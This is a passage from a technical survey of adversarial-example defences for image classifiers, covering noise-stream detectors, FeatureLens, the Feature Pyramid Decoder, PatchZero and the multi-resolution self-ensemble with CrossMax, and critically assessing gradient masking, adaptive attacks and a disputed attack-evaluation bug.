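Bilinear pooling joins the two streams by multiplying every channel of one by every channel of the other at each grid cell, then adding up the products over the grid. If the colour channels at a cell are (2, 1) and the noise channels are (3, 0), the products are 6, 0, 3 and 0. A product is large only where both features are strong in the same place, so the result can capture combinations that adding or stacking the features would leave to later layers. For the ImageNet version, which has 512 channels in each stream,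 full bilinear pooling would produce 262,144 numbers. Gao and colleagues instead use a compact approximation with only thousands, followed by two fully connected layers and a final decision.

They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes. For the colour datasets, they trained it on PGD images at 8/255. On ImageNet, it detected between 94% and 100% of the images made by five attack methods on VGG-16, also at 8/255. They also compared it with versions that used only one stream. The table gives the percentages detected on ImageNet.

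| Detector | FGSM, 2/255 | PGD, 2/255 | Iterative FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Iterative FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 31.6 | 31.0 | 21.2 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 53.2 |
| Noise only | 80.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 91.2 |
| Both | 75.2 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 94.4 |

At the perturbation size used in training, the fused detector did at least as well as either stream alone. At 2/255, it detected fewer images than the noise stream alone for all five attacks. The training images had large perturbations that the colour stream could recognise, so the fused detector may have learned to rely on colour evidence that small perturbations do not provide. These detection rates are reported without the matching false positive rates, but the noise stream also had a higher AUROC than the fused detector for four of the five attacks.

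Gao and colleagues use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe only the attacker's knowledge of the classifier. The white-box attacker has the gradients of the classifier used in training the detector, while the black-box attacker makes the images on a different classifier. Neither knows about the detector. An attacker who did would not need an approximation like the one used against SPAM, because the three noise filters are ordinary convolutions with fixed weights, so gradients pass straight through them. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the blurring defence worked for the same reason.

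### Adding noise to the classifier's own features

In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues came closer to fusing noise with the protected network's internal features. They added a noise stream to Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes its input from a hidden layer of the classifier. For attacks made on VGG-16, this raised the share of FGSM images caught from 39.6% to 64.8%, and of PGD images from 91.3% to 99.2%. But when the images were made by attacking three other classifiers, the combined detector caught only 20–29% of them, while the colour-and-noise detector caught 51–99%.

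Gao and colleagues conclude that detectors which depend on a model's internals do not transfer to other models. The comparison may be a little unfair to these detectors. An image made to fool MobileNet may not fool VGG-16, in which case its activations in VGG-16 might look ordinary. Missing such an image does not harm the system that the detector protects.

### Fusion for unfamiliar datasets

Li, Angelov and Suri (2023), in *Domain Generalization and Feature Fusion for Cross-domain Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Detection*, tried to make a detector work on datasets not used in its training. Their system attacks each image at several random strengths, passes the versions through a feature extractor, and fuses the resulting maps from different layers, without a separate noise stream.

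The fusion network follows BiFPN, a feature pyramid that passes information from coarse maps to fine ones and back. The three-level version resizes the coarsest map, stacks it with the middle one and applies a convolution. It does the same with that result and the finest map, and another convolution updates the middle level. A detector then takes the fused features and also reconstructs the clean image.

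The training procedure addresses the change of dataset by pairing one feature extractor with several detectors, each tuned to a different dataset, and penalising the extractor whenever any detector is wrong. It trains the final detector in the same way, by pairing it with several extractors.

Li and colleagues trained their detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and tested it on 10,000 images from ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other unusual versions of ImageNet objects. Its accuracy was 75.0% against FGSM, 76.3% against PGD and 72.5% against SSAH, an attack that confines its changes to fine detail. The best competing method scored between 59% and 67%. When the detector was trained on only two datasets and the attack type was also new to it, its accuracy fell slightly, to between 69.5% and 73.8%.

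Removing the fusion network reduced average accuracy from 74.6% to 63.5%, and removing training across datasets instead reduced it to 61.8%, so the two parts mattered about equally. The version without both parts and an additional training loss scored 33.5%. This baseline is hard to interpret because it is well below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test set.

None of the attacks were designed to evade the detector. It is also unclear how the method would work in practice, where a system receives a single image that may already be adversarial and has no matching set of clean and attacked versions.

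### Image features without the network

In *FeatureLens*, published in December 2025, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue against using the classifier's internals at all. In their view, detectors that read activations or gradients overfit to one model, cost more to run as the number of protected models grows, and can't protect a model whose parameters are out of reach. Their own detector computes 51 numbers from the image:

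- nine describe how the image's energy is spread over coarse and fine detail;
- 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness;
- two describe edges and texture;
- one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters decides whether an image is adversarial. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

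Accuracy was 97.8–99.85% when the training and test attacks matched, and 86.17–99.6% when they differed. A detector that uses the classifier's activation patterns scored about 98–99% on matched attacks but averaged only about 85% on others. These results support the claim about generalisation, but only across attacks and against a small number of other detectors. The experiments do not vary the protected model, although a detector without access to the model's internals should have its clearest advantage there.

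The near-perfect figures also need explaining. FeatureLens with XGBoost reached 99.7% against the Carlini and Wagner attack, while the 34,671 SRM features, even with the map, detected 93% of the images. The attack settings may have differed, or the clean and adversarial files may have been resized or compressed differently, which would show up clearly in statistics of fine detail.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a linear rule can separate adversarial images from clean ones. But the proof constructs a different boundary for each clean image and its altered copy, while a detector needs one boundary that works for all images. A boundary can be drawn between any two distinct points.

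The main experiments do not include attacks designed to evade FeatureLens itself. Although FeatureLens is independent of the protected model, an attacker who knew its design could still target it, because all 51 features can be computed from the image alone. Most of the features vary smoothly with the pixels, and the attacker could replace the decision trees with a differentiable substitute, as Bryniarski and colleagues did with the linear ensemble.

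## Feature pyramids built into the classifier

The detectors described so far reject images that look suspicious. Two other defences, the Feature Pyramid Decoder (2020) and an attention-guided method (2025), build a feature pyramid into the classifier and try to label attacked images correctly without flagging them.

Classifiers with built-in feature pyramids produce no suspicion score, so testers can't measure a false positive rate, AUROC or SR@5. They compare accuracy on clean images with robust accuracy instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) defines the goal as f(x + δ) = y for any small perturbation δ, where f is the classifier, x is the image and y is the correct label. It also notes that stronger attacks later broke almost all the defences tested this way.

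The attacker's task is also simpler, because there is only one model to fool and no second gradient to balance against the first. PGD on the complete defended network is therefore already an informed, or white-box, attack. In the black-box attacks used here, the attacker makes the images on a substitute network and relies on them also fooling the defended one. The main danger in a white-box test is gradient masking, which can make a weak classifier look robust.

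### The Decoder from input to output

In *Enhancing Intrinsic Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pyramid Decoder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2020) set out to build a defence that did not depend on training against particular attacks. They added several modules to an ordinary convolutional network such as a ResNet.

1. The front denoising module processes the image. It consists of the network's own blocks, with denoising layers added to the first two.
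2. The restoration module takes the feature maps from every block except the first, enlarges them to a common size and fuses them. Further layers turn the result into an image with the same resolution as the input.
3. A middle denoising layer cleans up noise that the restoration itself has introduced.
4. The restored image passes through the back denoising module, which shares its weights with the front one. In effect, the network looks at the picture twice.
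5. A final layer computes a score for each class, and a squeezing function limits the scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

The Decoder is named after the second step. Like the Feature Pyramid Network, it enlarges coarse maps to combine them with finer ones, but it outputs a picture instead of a set of maps.

The denoising layers compare every cell of a feature map with every other cell. In its basic form, the operation is

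$$y_i = x_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j$$

where x_i holds the channel values at cell i and N is the number of cells. The dot product is large for cells with similar, strong features, so each cell receives an average weighted towards cells that resemble it. A disturbance in a single cell has little effect on that average. An attacker who can change the whole image, however, can disturb many cells in the same way, and the average will then contain the disturbance too. The layer also adds back the original features x_i, along with any perturbation in them.

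### Limiting the class scores

The squeezing function in the last step is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues chose it to limit the Lipschitz constant of the classification layer, the largest possible ratio between a change in the layer's output and the change in its input that caused it. Their argument relies on the squeezing function having a small Lipschitz constant. The constant of tanh is 1, so it mainly flattens large scores and doesn't dampen small changes to a score near zero.

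With ten classes and scores between −1 and 1, the network can never assign a class a probability above about 45%. Tanh also shrinks an attacker's gradients, since its slope is only about 0.0002 at a score of 5. PGD can still work with small gradients because it uses only their signs, but in 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for scores above about 9, and the gradient through that score becomes zero.

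An attacker can remove this obstacle by leaving out tanh when creating the adversarial image. Tanh always increases, so it never changes the order of the class scores. Apart from ties caused by rounding, an image that fools the network without tanh therefore also fools the network with it. In a test on handwritten digits, adding tanh raised accuracy under a black-box attack from 61.2% to 69.1%, but accuracy under a white-box attack stayed at about 0.3%.

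### Two training phases

The Decoder learns from clean images with random noise added, which changes each pixel value by a random amount within the perturbation budget. Training then has two phases.

In the first phase, the network restores and classifies the noisy image. If the restored image is too far from the clean original, training updates only the front and restoration modules. Once the restoration error falls below a threshold, training updates the whole network using both the restoration and classification errors.

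In the second phase, the complete network takes the restored image as input, then restores and classifies it again. Training updates all the weights using both errors. Accuracy under white-box PGD on MNIST was 25.6% with both phases, compared with 8.6% with the first phase alone.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because an attacker chooses the direction of every change. Suppose a class score were a plain weighted sum of the 12,288 values in a 64×64 colour image, with weights of equal size. The worst change within the budget would then move the score by 192 times the standard deviation that uniform noise produces. A real network is not a weighted sum, but the comparison shows why a network can do well on noisy images and still fail under PGD. Li and colleagues also trained some versions on adversarial images, which shows what the Decoder adds to that stronger training.

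### Results on handwritten digits

The white-box attacks targeted the whole network, including the added modules, so the attacker had gradients from input to output. The next table gives the percentage of MNIST images that a 101-layer ResNet still classified correctly at an L∞ budget of 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD took 100 steps of 0.1.

| Version | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
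| Original | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| With the Decoder | 31 | 0 | 88 |
| Original, trained on PGD images | 92 | 76 | 90 |
| With the Decoder, trained on PGD images | 87 | 64 | 78 |

Without adversarial training, the Decoder did not withstand PGD at all. The same design had kept 25.6% accuracy in the earlier test, which used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 at the same budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a stronger attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy if a model is truly robust, so the 25.6% probably resulted from weak attack settings.

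The 88% under the Carlini and Wagner attack is misleading for a similar reason. PGD found an adversarial version of essentially every image within the same budget, so Carlini and Wagner's attack must have missed some. Li and colleagues averaged the results over seven attacks, including some with an L2 budget, and reported 59.5% for the Decoder and 27.6% for the original. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the lowest figure matters more than the average.

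When both versions were trained on PGD images, the Decoder lowered robust accuracy under all three attacks in the table. Li and colleagues point out that the Decoder also slows attacks, which might discourage an attacker with limited time or money. The successful PGD attack took 72 minutes against the Decoder and 46 minutes against the original network, so the delay is a modest obstacle at best.

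### Results on house numbers and photographs

The Decoder looked much better on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attack budget was 8/256, and PGD took 40 steps of 2/256. The table again gives the percentage of images that each of three networks classified correctly under white-box attack.

| Version | ResNet-101, FGSM | ResNet-101, PGD | ResNet-50, FGSM | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNeXt-50, FGSM | ResNeXt-50, PGD |
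|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| With the Decoder | 44 | 44 | 33 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Original, trained on PGD images | 57 | 36 | 55 | 26 | 58 | 36 |
| With the Decoder, trained on PGD images | 48 | 47 | 39 | 35 | 80 | 78 |

In these results, the Decoder by itself withstands PGD better than adversarial training, and on ResNeXt-50 its robust accuracy is more than twice as high. Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-101 on two sets of object photographs, CALTECH-101 and CALTECH-256, with the same PGD settings. The Decoder kept 61.8% accuracy on CALTECH-101, about 35 points more than the original network, and 49.8% on CALTECH-256, where the original network's accuracy fell to zero.

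In the paper's examples, the restored image looks much the same whether the input was clean or attacked. They come from the ResNet-101 version on SVHN, which still mislabelled 56% of the attacked images. A restored image can look clean to a person and still contain a perturbation that fools the second pass through the network.

### Signs of gradient masking

Several patterns in these results suggest that the white-box attacks did not work properly. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses two checks: a many-step attack should do more damage than a single-step attack, and a white-box attack should do more damage than a black-box attack.

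On SVHN, the Decoder fails the first check. PGD's 40 steps lowered accuracy no more than FGSM's single step on two of the three networks, and by only three points more on the third. Against the original networks trained on PGD images, the extra steps lowered accuracy by a further 21 to 29 points, so the same attack settings were effective when gradients were informative.

The version of ResNeXt-50 with both the Decoder and adversarial training fails the second check. Its accuracy was 78% under white-box PGD but 62% when the attacker made the images on the original, undefended ResNeXt-50. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so 62% is closer to an upper limit on the network's robustness. (The comparison assumes that both attacks had the same budget, as the description of the experiments suggests. Some black-box accuracies also exceed the accuracy on clean images, so the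 sets of test images may have differed.)

Li and colleagues attributed the uneven black-box results partly to failed attacks on the Decoder when it served as the substitute, which left many of the "adversarial" images clean. This can't explain the 62%, because the substitute in that test was an undefended network. The explanation also implies that gradient attacks on the Decoder often fail.

The results for the L2 attacks support the same conclusion. On ResNeXt-50 with the Decoder, the Carlini and Wagner attack failed on 86% of images and DeepFool failed on 83%. In their usual form, neither attack limits how much the image may change. If that form was used here, Athalye and colleagues' argument about unlimited attacks applies again, and the failures show that the searches got stuck.

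Li and colleagues argued that the Decoder does not rely on masked gradients because every part of it is differentiable. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found that a fully differentiable model can still mask gradients. They put a differentiable denoising network, with a skip connection that carries its input forward, in front of a frozen classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one pass through the training data, at a very low learning rate.

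A PGD attack with 50 steps and five restarts lowered the accuracy of such models by only a few percentage points. An adaptive attack using a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces part of it with a simpler function when computing gradients.

AutoAttack, a widely used package of automatic attacks, did not reliably reveal the problem. Boytsov and colleagues combined three models with adversarially trained classifiers and chose among them at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, this ensemble was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack but 18.2% under the adaptive attack. Like these models, the Decoder denoises the image before classifying it and has skip connections, but its training is quite different. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the Decoder masks its gradients,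 but it removes the main argument against that explanation.

### What an independent test would need

No outside group appears to have published an attack on the Decoder. Li and colleagues released their network for others to test and acknowledged that more effective attacks might exist. An independent test should start with PGD on the complete network, using many more steps and several random restarts, and compute the loss from the class scores before tanh is applied.

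The tester should then try BPDA on the restoration step. The restored image is supposed to match the input, so the attack can run the full network forwards and compute gradients as if restoration had returned the input unchanged. This would avoid passing gradients through the first half of the defence. If restoration removes the perturbation, the attack will fail even though its gradients are usable.

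Adversarial images transferred from other models and attacks that need no gradients would be a further check. The tester should count an image as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. *Fortified Networks* (2018) also recommends a long PGD run with no limit on the perturbation, the kind of check that exposed the faulty attack on Deep Neural Rejection. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they defeated, so a standard package of attacks can't replace this kind of testing.

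### Shifted and weakened attention

In *Universal attention guided adversarial defense using feature pyramid and non-local mechanisms*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide attacks into two groups by how they affect a model's attention, roughly the parts of an image that most influence its answer. Attention-shifting attacks move the attention elsewhere, as when a classifier given a photograph of a dog starts to rely on the grass behind it. Attention-attenuation attacks weaken the attention, so the model may still focus on the dog but respond less strongly to it.

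Each group has its own module. The Feature Pyramid-based Attention Space-guided module (FPAS) counters shifts of attention. A pyramid plausibly helps because its merged maps indicate both what an object is and where it is. The Attention-based Non-Local module (ANL) counters weakened attention. Non-local operations, like the Decoder's denoising layers, let each position use information from all the others, so evidence from other parts of an object could strengthen a response that an attack has weakened.

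Gu and colleagues added both modules to a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, within a boosting framework. Boosting combines several models, typically by training each new one to correct the errors of earlier ones. The team reports that the average defence rate improved by 5.47% and 7.74% over the baseline, even when the adversarial images also contained patches.

The abstract omits the datasets, the attacks, the perturbation budget, and whether the attacker had gradients through both modules and the boosted combination. The figures therefore can't establish robustness to an informed attacker. They are also averages, which can hide an attack that succeeds every time, as the Decoder's MNIST results show.

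The division into two kinds of attack describes existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about the defence need not follow it. Such an attacker could add a penalty to the loss for changes in the position or strength of the model's attention, then search for an image that changes the label but barely affects either. No independent test of this defence appears to exist either. Such a test would have to use gradients computed through the complete boosted model and include this kind of attack, as well as attacks on each module separately.

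### Flagging the pixels of a patch

Pyramid features can also flag attacked parts of an image. An adversarial patch covers a small region but may change the pixels there greatly, so an attacker can print it as a sticker and put it in a real scene. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) looks for the patch pixel by pixel and paints over it before the image reaches the classifier.

The patch detector is PSPNet, the Pyramid Scene Parsing Network, which assigns a label to every pixel. It summarises a deep feature map over regions of several sizes and combines the summaries, so each pixel's label can depend on both nearby detail and the wider scene. PSPNet builds its pyramid from a feature map at one depth, whereas the Feature Pyramid Network merges maps from several depths.

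The detector estimates the probability that each pixel is unmanipulated. The system thresholds these probabilities at 0.5 to obtain a mask, enlarges the masked region by a few pixels to catch the patch's border, and fills it with the dataset's average pixel values. The classifier needs no retraining. Xu and colleagues also used the method with object detectors and video classifiers.

The threshold has no useful gradient, so they attacked their own system with BPDA, replacing the threshold with a smooth S-shaped function when computing gradients. They also trained the detector against this attack, first on patches made against the classifier alone, then on new patches made at every training step against the detector and classifier together.

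The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly when a patch covered 2% of the image. Masked PGD and masked AutoPGD are versions of the usual attacks that change only the pixels inside the patch.

| System and attacker | No attack | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.6 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| PatchZero, attacker ignores the detector | 81.5 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
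| PatchZero, attacker targets both | 81.5 | 55.5 | 70.0 |
| Perfect knowledge of the patch's location | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.3 |

PatchZero's accuracy under masked PGD fell by 20 points when the attacker knew the detector, but it was still far higher than the undefended network's. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite scenes, with patches covering 9% of the image, the same knowledge lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 81.2%. PatchCleanser, an earlier defence that requires the patch size in advance, had 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet under masked PGD. When the attacker targets PatchZero's detector, PatchZero falls behind PatchCleanser under masked PGD but stays ahead under masked AutoPGD (70.0% against 63.6%). The comparison is incomplete because Xu and colleagues had no adaptive attack on PatchCleanser.

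The adaptive attack was also fairly short. Masked PGD took 100 steps of 0.01, so a pixel value could go from 0 to 1 only if every step moved it in the same direction. Masked AutoPGD could change each value by at most 0.3, a limit that someone printing a sticker would not have. A longer attack without that limit might well reduce accuracy below 55.5%.

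## The multi-resolution self-ensemble and the dispute over its robustness

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that combines both scales and depths. The network receives noisy copies of an image at four resolutions, several of its layers each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax merges the predictions. The paper reports robust accuracy close to or above the best published results, even without adversarial training. Unlike the Feature Pyramid Decoder, this defence soon faced outside attackers. One of its designers checked the attackers' code and found a serious mistake, but a corrected attack later lowered the accuracy of one version of the defence from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

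### Four resolutions in one input

For a 32×32 CIFAR image, the defence prepares the input as follows.

1. Shrink the image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, and keep the original as well.
2. Enlarge the three small copies back to 32×32, which leaves them increasingly blurred.
3. Alter each copy at random by adding noise, shifting it by up to three pixels, and slightly changing its contrast and colour.
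4. Stack the four copies. Each has three colour channels, so the network receives 12 channels instead of three.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled this on human vision, in which the eye constantly makes small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze. They took ResNets already trained on ImageNet, replaced the first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and the last with one for the new classes, and trained the whole network a little further.

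The multi-resolution self-ensemble builds its pyramid from copies of the picture itself, whereas the Feature Pyramid Network uses maps that the network has computed. The self-ensemble's network processes all the copies in a single pass.

This plausibly helps because fine, noise-like perturbations mostly disappear from the coarse copies. Each pixel of the 4×4 copy covers an 8×8 block of the original, or 64 pixels. If shrinking averages the block, an attacker who raises half of those pixels by 8/255 and lowers the other half by the same amount leaves the coarse pixel unchanged. To move the coarse pixel by the full 8/255, the attacker has to move all 64 pixels by that amount in the same direction. Fine perturbations remain in the full-resolution copy, though, and smooth ones remain in all four copies.

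The random changes also complicate testing. The paper gives the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Attacks are usually limited to changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, so the noise is three to six times that limit. A fair test therefore has to average gradients over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

### Predictions from intermediate layers

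Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained linear probes on a 152-layer ResNet to find out what an attack does at each depth. A linear probe is a single linear layer that predicts the class from one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. They made 128 adversarial images at 8/255, targeting only the network's final output.

The probes' accuracy fell only slightly at most depths and collapsed only near the end of the network. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in the very last layers. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most of the probes would still classify it as a dog.

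In a second experiment, the designers attacked one probe at a time, at depths from the first layer to the last, with 512 images for each. Accuracy at the attacked layer dropped to zero, but attacks on early layers mainly affected early layers, and the same was true of the middle and late ones. The designers call this "adversarial layer de-correlation" and describe a rough split of the layers into three groups.

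This is some of the most direct evidence for the weak version of the multi-layer hypothesis, that attacks leave traces in layers the attacker ignored. It has little bearing on the strong version, because each attack targeted one layer and wasn't designed to disturb the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a single perturbation within the budget can fool all the layers. The split into three groups also suggests that an attacker faces closer to three obstacles than fifty, since layers within a group tend to fail together.

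The early probes are of limited use in any case because they are less accurate on clean images. Without the multi-resolution input, using CrossMax to combine the probes of an ordinary ResNet or vision transformer left some robust accuracy at 5/255, while using a plain mean left none at around 3/255. Both perturbation sizes are below the standard budget.

### CrossMax on three layers

A mean of the layers' scores gives an attacker an easy target, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh all the others. CrossMax tries to prevent this in three steps. Write z for the logits, with ℓ for the layer and c for the class:

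$$a_{\ell,c} = z_{\ell,c} - \max_{c'} z_{\ell,c'}, \qquad b_{\ell,c} = a_{\ell,c} - \max_{\ell'} a_{\ell',c}$$

The first step subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that the layer's top-scoring class gets 0 and the rest get negative numbers. The second step subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, CrossMax takes the k-th highest of the adjusted scores for each class, and the class with the largest result wins. The designers mostly used the third-highest when combining layers and the median when combining whole networks of similar quality.

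The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a single extravagant bid doesn't set the price. Suppose there are three layers and two classes, k is 2, and an attacker controls the third layer.

| | Logits (class one, class two) | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4, 1 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
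| Layer 2 | 3, 2 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0, 9 | −9, 0 | −9, 0 |
| Mean | 2.3, 4 | | |
| Second-highest | | | 0, −1 |

The mean picks class two because of the single 9, while CrossMax picks class one, by 0 to −1. If the attacker raised the 9 to 900, the mean for class two would rise to 301, but the CrossMax scores would stay the same. To make CrossMax pick class two, the attacker has to change a second layer. Changing layer 2 from (3, 2) to (2, 3) would be enough, since class two would then score 0 and class one −1.

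The second subtraction changes nothing in this example, because each class already has the top score in at least one layer. In other cases, it can produce a tie even when every layer scores the same class much higher. If all three layers return (5, 0), the first subtraction gives (0, −5) three times. The highest value for class two is then −5, and subtracting it turns all of that class's values into 0, which ties it with class one. This happens because CrossMax rewards consistency between layers, even when they consistently give a class a low score. Real layers rarely match so exactly, but the example shows that the final scores are a poor guide to how confident the layers were.

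The gain also depends on doing both subtractions in the order above. With ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks at 4/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22% with both in that order, 4% with neither or only the first, and 0% with only the second or with the order reversed.

### The claimed accuracy

The designers tested the full defence at 8/255 using AutoAttack's setting for randomised models. The table gives the percentage of images that the 152-layer ResNet classified correctly under attack. The last two columns are for versions also trained for a few epochs on FGSM images.

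| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, FGSM-trained | CIFAR-100, FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 37.5 |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1 | 46.3 | 67.9 | 47.9 |
| Three such networks, joined by CrossMax | 71.9 | 48.2 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Best earlier defence, adversarially trained | – | – | 73.7 | 42.7 |

Combining the layers added 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100 over the multi-resolution input alone. These results would be remarkable if correct, because a brief fine-tuning on clean images roughly equalled adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute and had produced most of the progress on this benchmark.

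The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images, so the 71.9% has a sampling error of about eight points either way, which makes the comparison with earlier defences less reliable than it looks.

The measured robustness also depends on how one counts successful attacks. The paper lists the accuracy left after each attack in the sequence, and these figures are lower than the headline ones. On CIFAR-100, the combination of three networks without adversarial training had 37.3% accuracy left after the second attack, below the earlier record of 42.7%. The headline 48.2% apparently comes from running the finished images through the randomised network again, which then correctly classified some images it had misclassified before. For a network without randomness, the two counts would be the same. Counting the second run is defensible for a random defence, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether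 the attack produced images that work across many random draws.

Another result should have raised suspicion. When the designers applied CrossMax to three snapshots from the last epochs of one training run, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.4% to 68.0%, which they found somewhat surprising. Three nearly identical networks should share most of their weaknesses, so it is hard to see where 27 points of real robustness would come from.

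The other is the role of the learning rate. Networks trained at higher rates were just as accurate on clean images, but only those trained at a very low rate appeared robust, and this apparent robustness peaked early and then declined. Boytsov and colleagues also used a very low learning rate and very little training to produce their models with masked gradients. The resemblance was a reason to test for masking, though it isn't proof.

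Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that if CrossMax was masking the gradients, replacing its last step with a mean should make the robustness collapse. On an FGSM-trained CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under attack was 57.8% with full CrossMax, 39.1% with both subtractions followed by a mean, and 40.6% with a plain mean. They concluded that gradient masking was very unlikely.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because every version in the comparison still had the noisy multi-resolution input. If that input masks gradients, it would do so in all of them. One would also expect a fall of 17 to 19 points if CrossMax caused part of the masking.

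### The first attack report and its bug

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that the defence was not robust. They attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking, and their attack reduced the defended classifier's robust accuracy to almost zero.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the image that the previous round had produced. The code limited the perturbation to 8/255 from the start of each round, rather than from the original image, so the total could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. A pixel value of 60, for example, could rise to 68 in the first round and to 220 by the twentieth. Continuing from an earlier result is a normal way to refine an attack, provided that every round measures the perturbation from the original image.

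In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported that he found the problem after failing to reproduce the attack's results with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. When he ran the attackers' code, the largest change was about 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. One of the resulting images differed from its original by 83/255, a clearly visible change.

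Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. By then the mistaken result had been public for less than three weeks.

Anyone can check the images from a successful attack with a single line of code that compares each finished image with its original and confirms that no value has changed by more than ε. Running this check would have caught this bug in the first batch.

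### Fort's case for remaining robustness

The bug invalidated the near-zero accuracy, but it didn't show that the original claim was correct. Fort argued that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when an attack stayed within the budget. He ran his own adaptive attack on a self-ensemble that used all 54 layers of predictions from the 152-layer ResNet, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a much weaker version, taken from a public demonstration notebook.

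Even this figure is well below the original paper's claims of 46% for a single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100 and 48% for three together. If the 54-layer model was comparable, an informed attack by one of the defence's own designers may have removed about half of the claimed accuracy. As with any attack, the remaining accuracy is only an upper limit on the model's robustness.

Fort also questioned whether the successful attacks should all count as failures. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images whose perturbations stayed within 8/255. The attacks had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one image and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the new answers. Fort argued that the model has not really made a mistake if the perturbation changes what people see.

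The point is fair in principle, because CIFAR images are tiny and often ambiguous, and the benchmark assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct answer. But two images chosen by the defence's designer can't show how often this happens, and Fort writes only that it was "not infrequent", without giving a count. Measuring it would require showing people a random sample of the attacked images along with the originals, since some of the originals may also be hard to recognise at 32×32 pixels. Until someone does this, there's no basis for subtracting such cases from the attack's success rate.

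### The corrected attack

The attackers then published a corrected report with additional authors, an account of the bug, and a more cautious title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*.

Zhang and colleagues began by testing the original evaluation. A unit test for an attack sets up a case in which an adversarial image is known to exist within the perturbation budget, and checks whether the attack finds it. A reliable attack should pass almost every time. The original evaluation passed only 60% of the time, so its failures to fool the defended classifier were weak evidence that no adversarial image existed.

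They then changed the attack in three ways:

- they replaced CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers' predictions when computing gradients;
- they used EoT to deal with the random input;
- they ran the search for more steps.

The need for averaging follows from the size of the noise, and a search with noisy gradients naturally takes longer. The first change is the most specific to this defence, and the CrossMax formula shows why it matters. Suppose the attacker wants class two and has not yet captured any layer. The logits are (4, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 1), so class two trails by 3, 1 and 4 points. After the first subtraction its values are −3, −1 and −4. The second subtraction takes away the best of them, −1, which leaves −2, 0 and −3. With k = 2, the final score for class two is

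$$(-3) - (-1) = -2$$

An attacker following the gradient tries to raise this score. Raising the −3 helps the attack by making layer 1 more favourable to class two. But lowering the −1 also raises the score, so the gradient step also makes layer 2 less favourable to class two. This pushes layer 2, the layer closest to being fooled, back towards the right answer. Layer 3 gets no gradient.

The attacker can't make progress by lowering the score of class one either. Every layer ranks that class first, so its score is exactly 0 and stays at 0 when the logits change slightly. That part of the gradient is zero until enough layers rank another class first.

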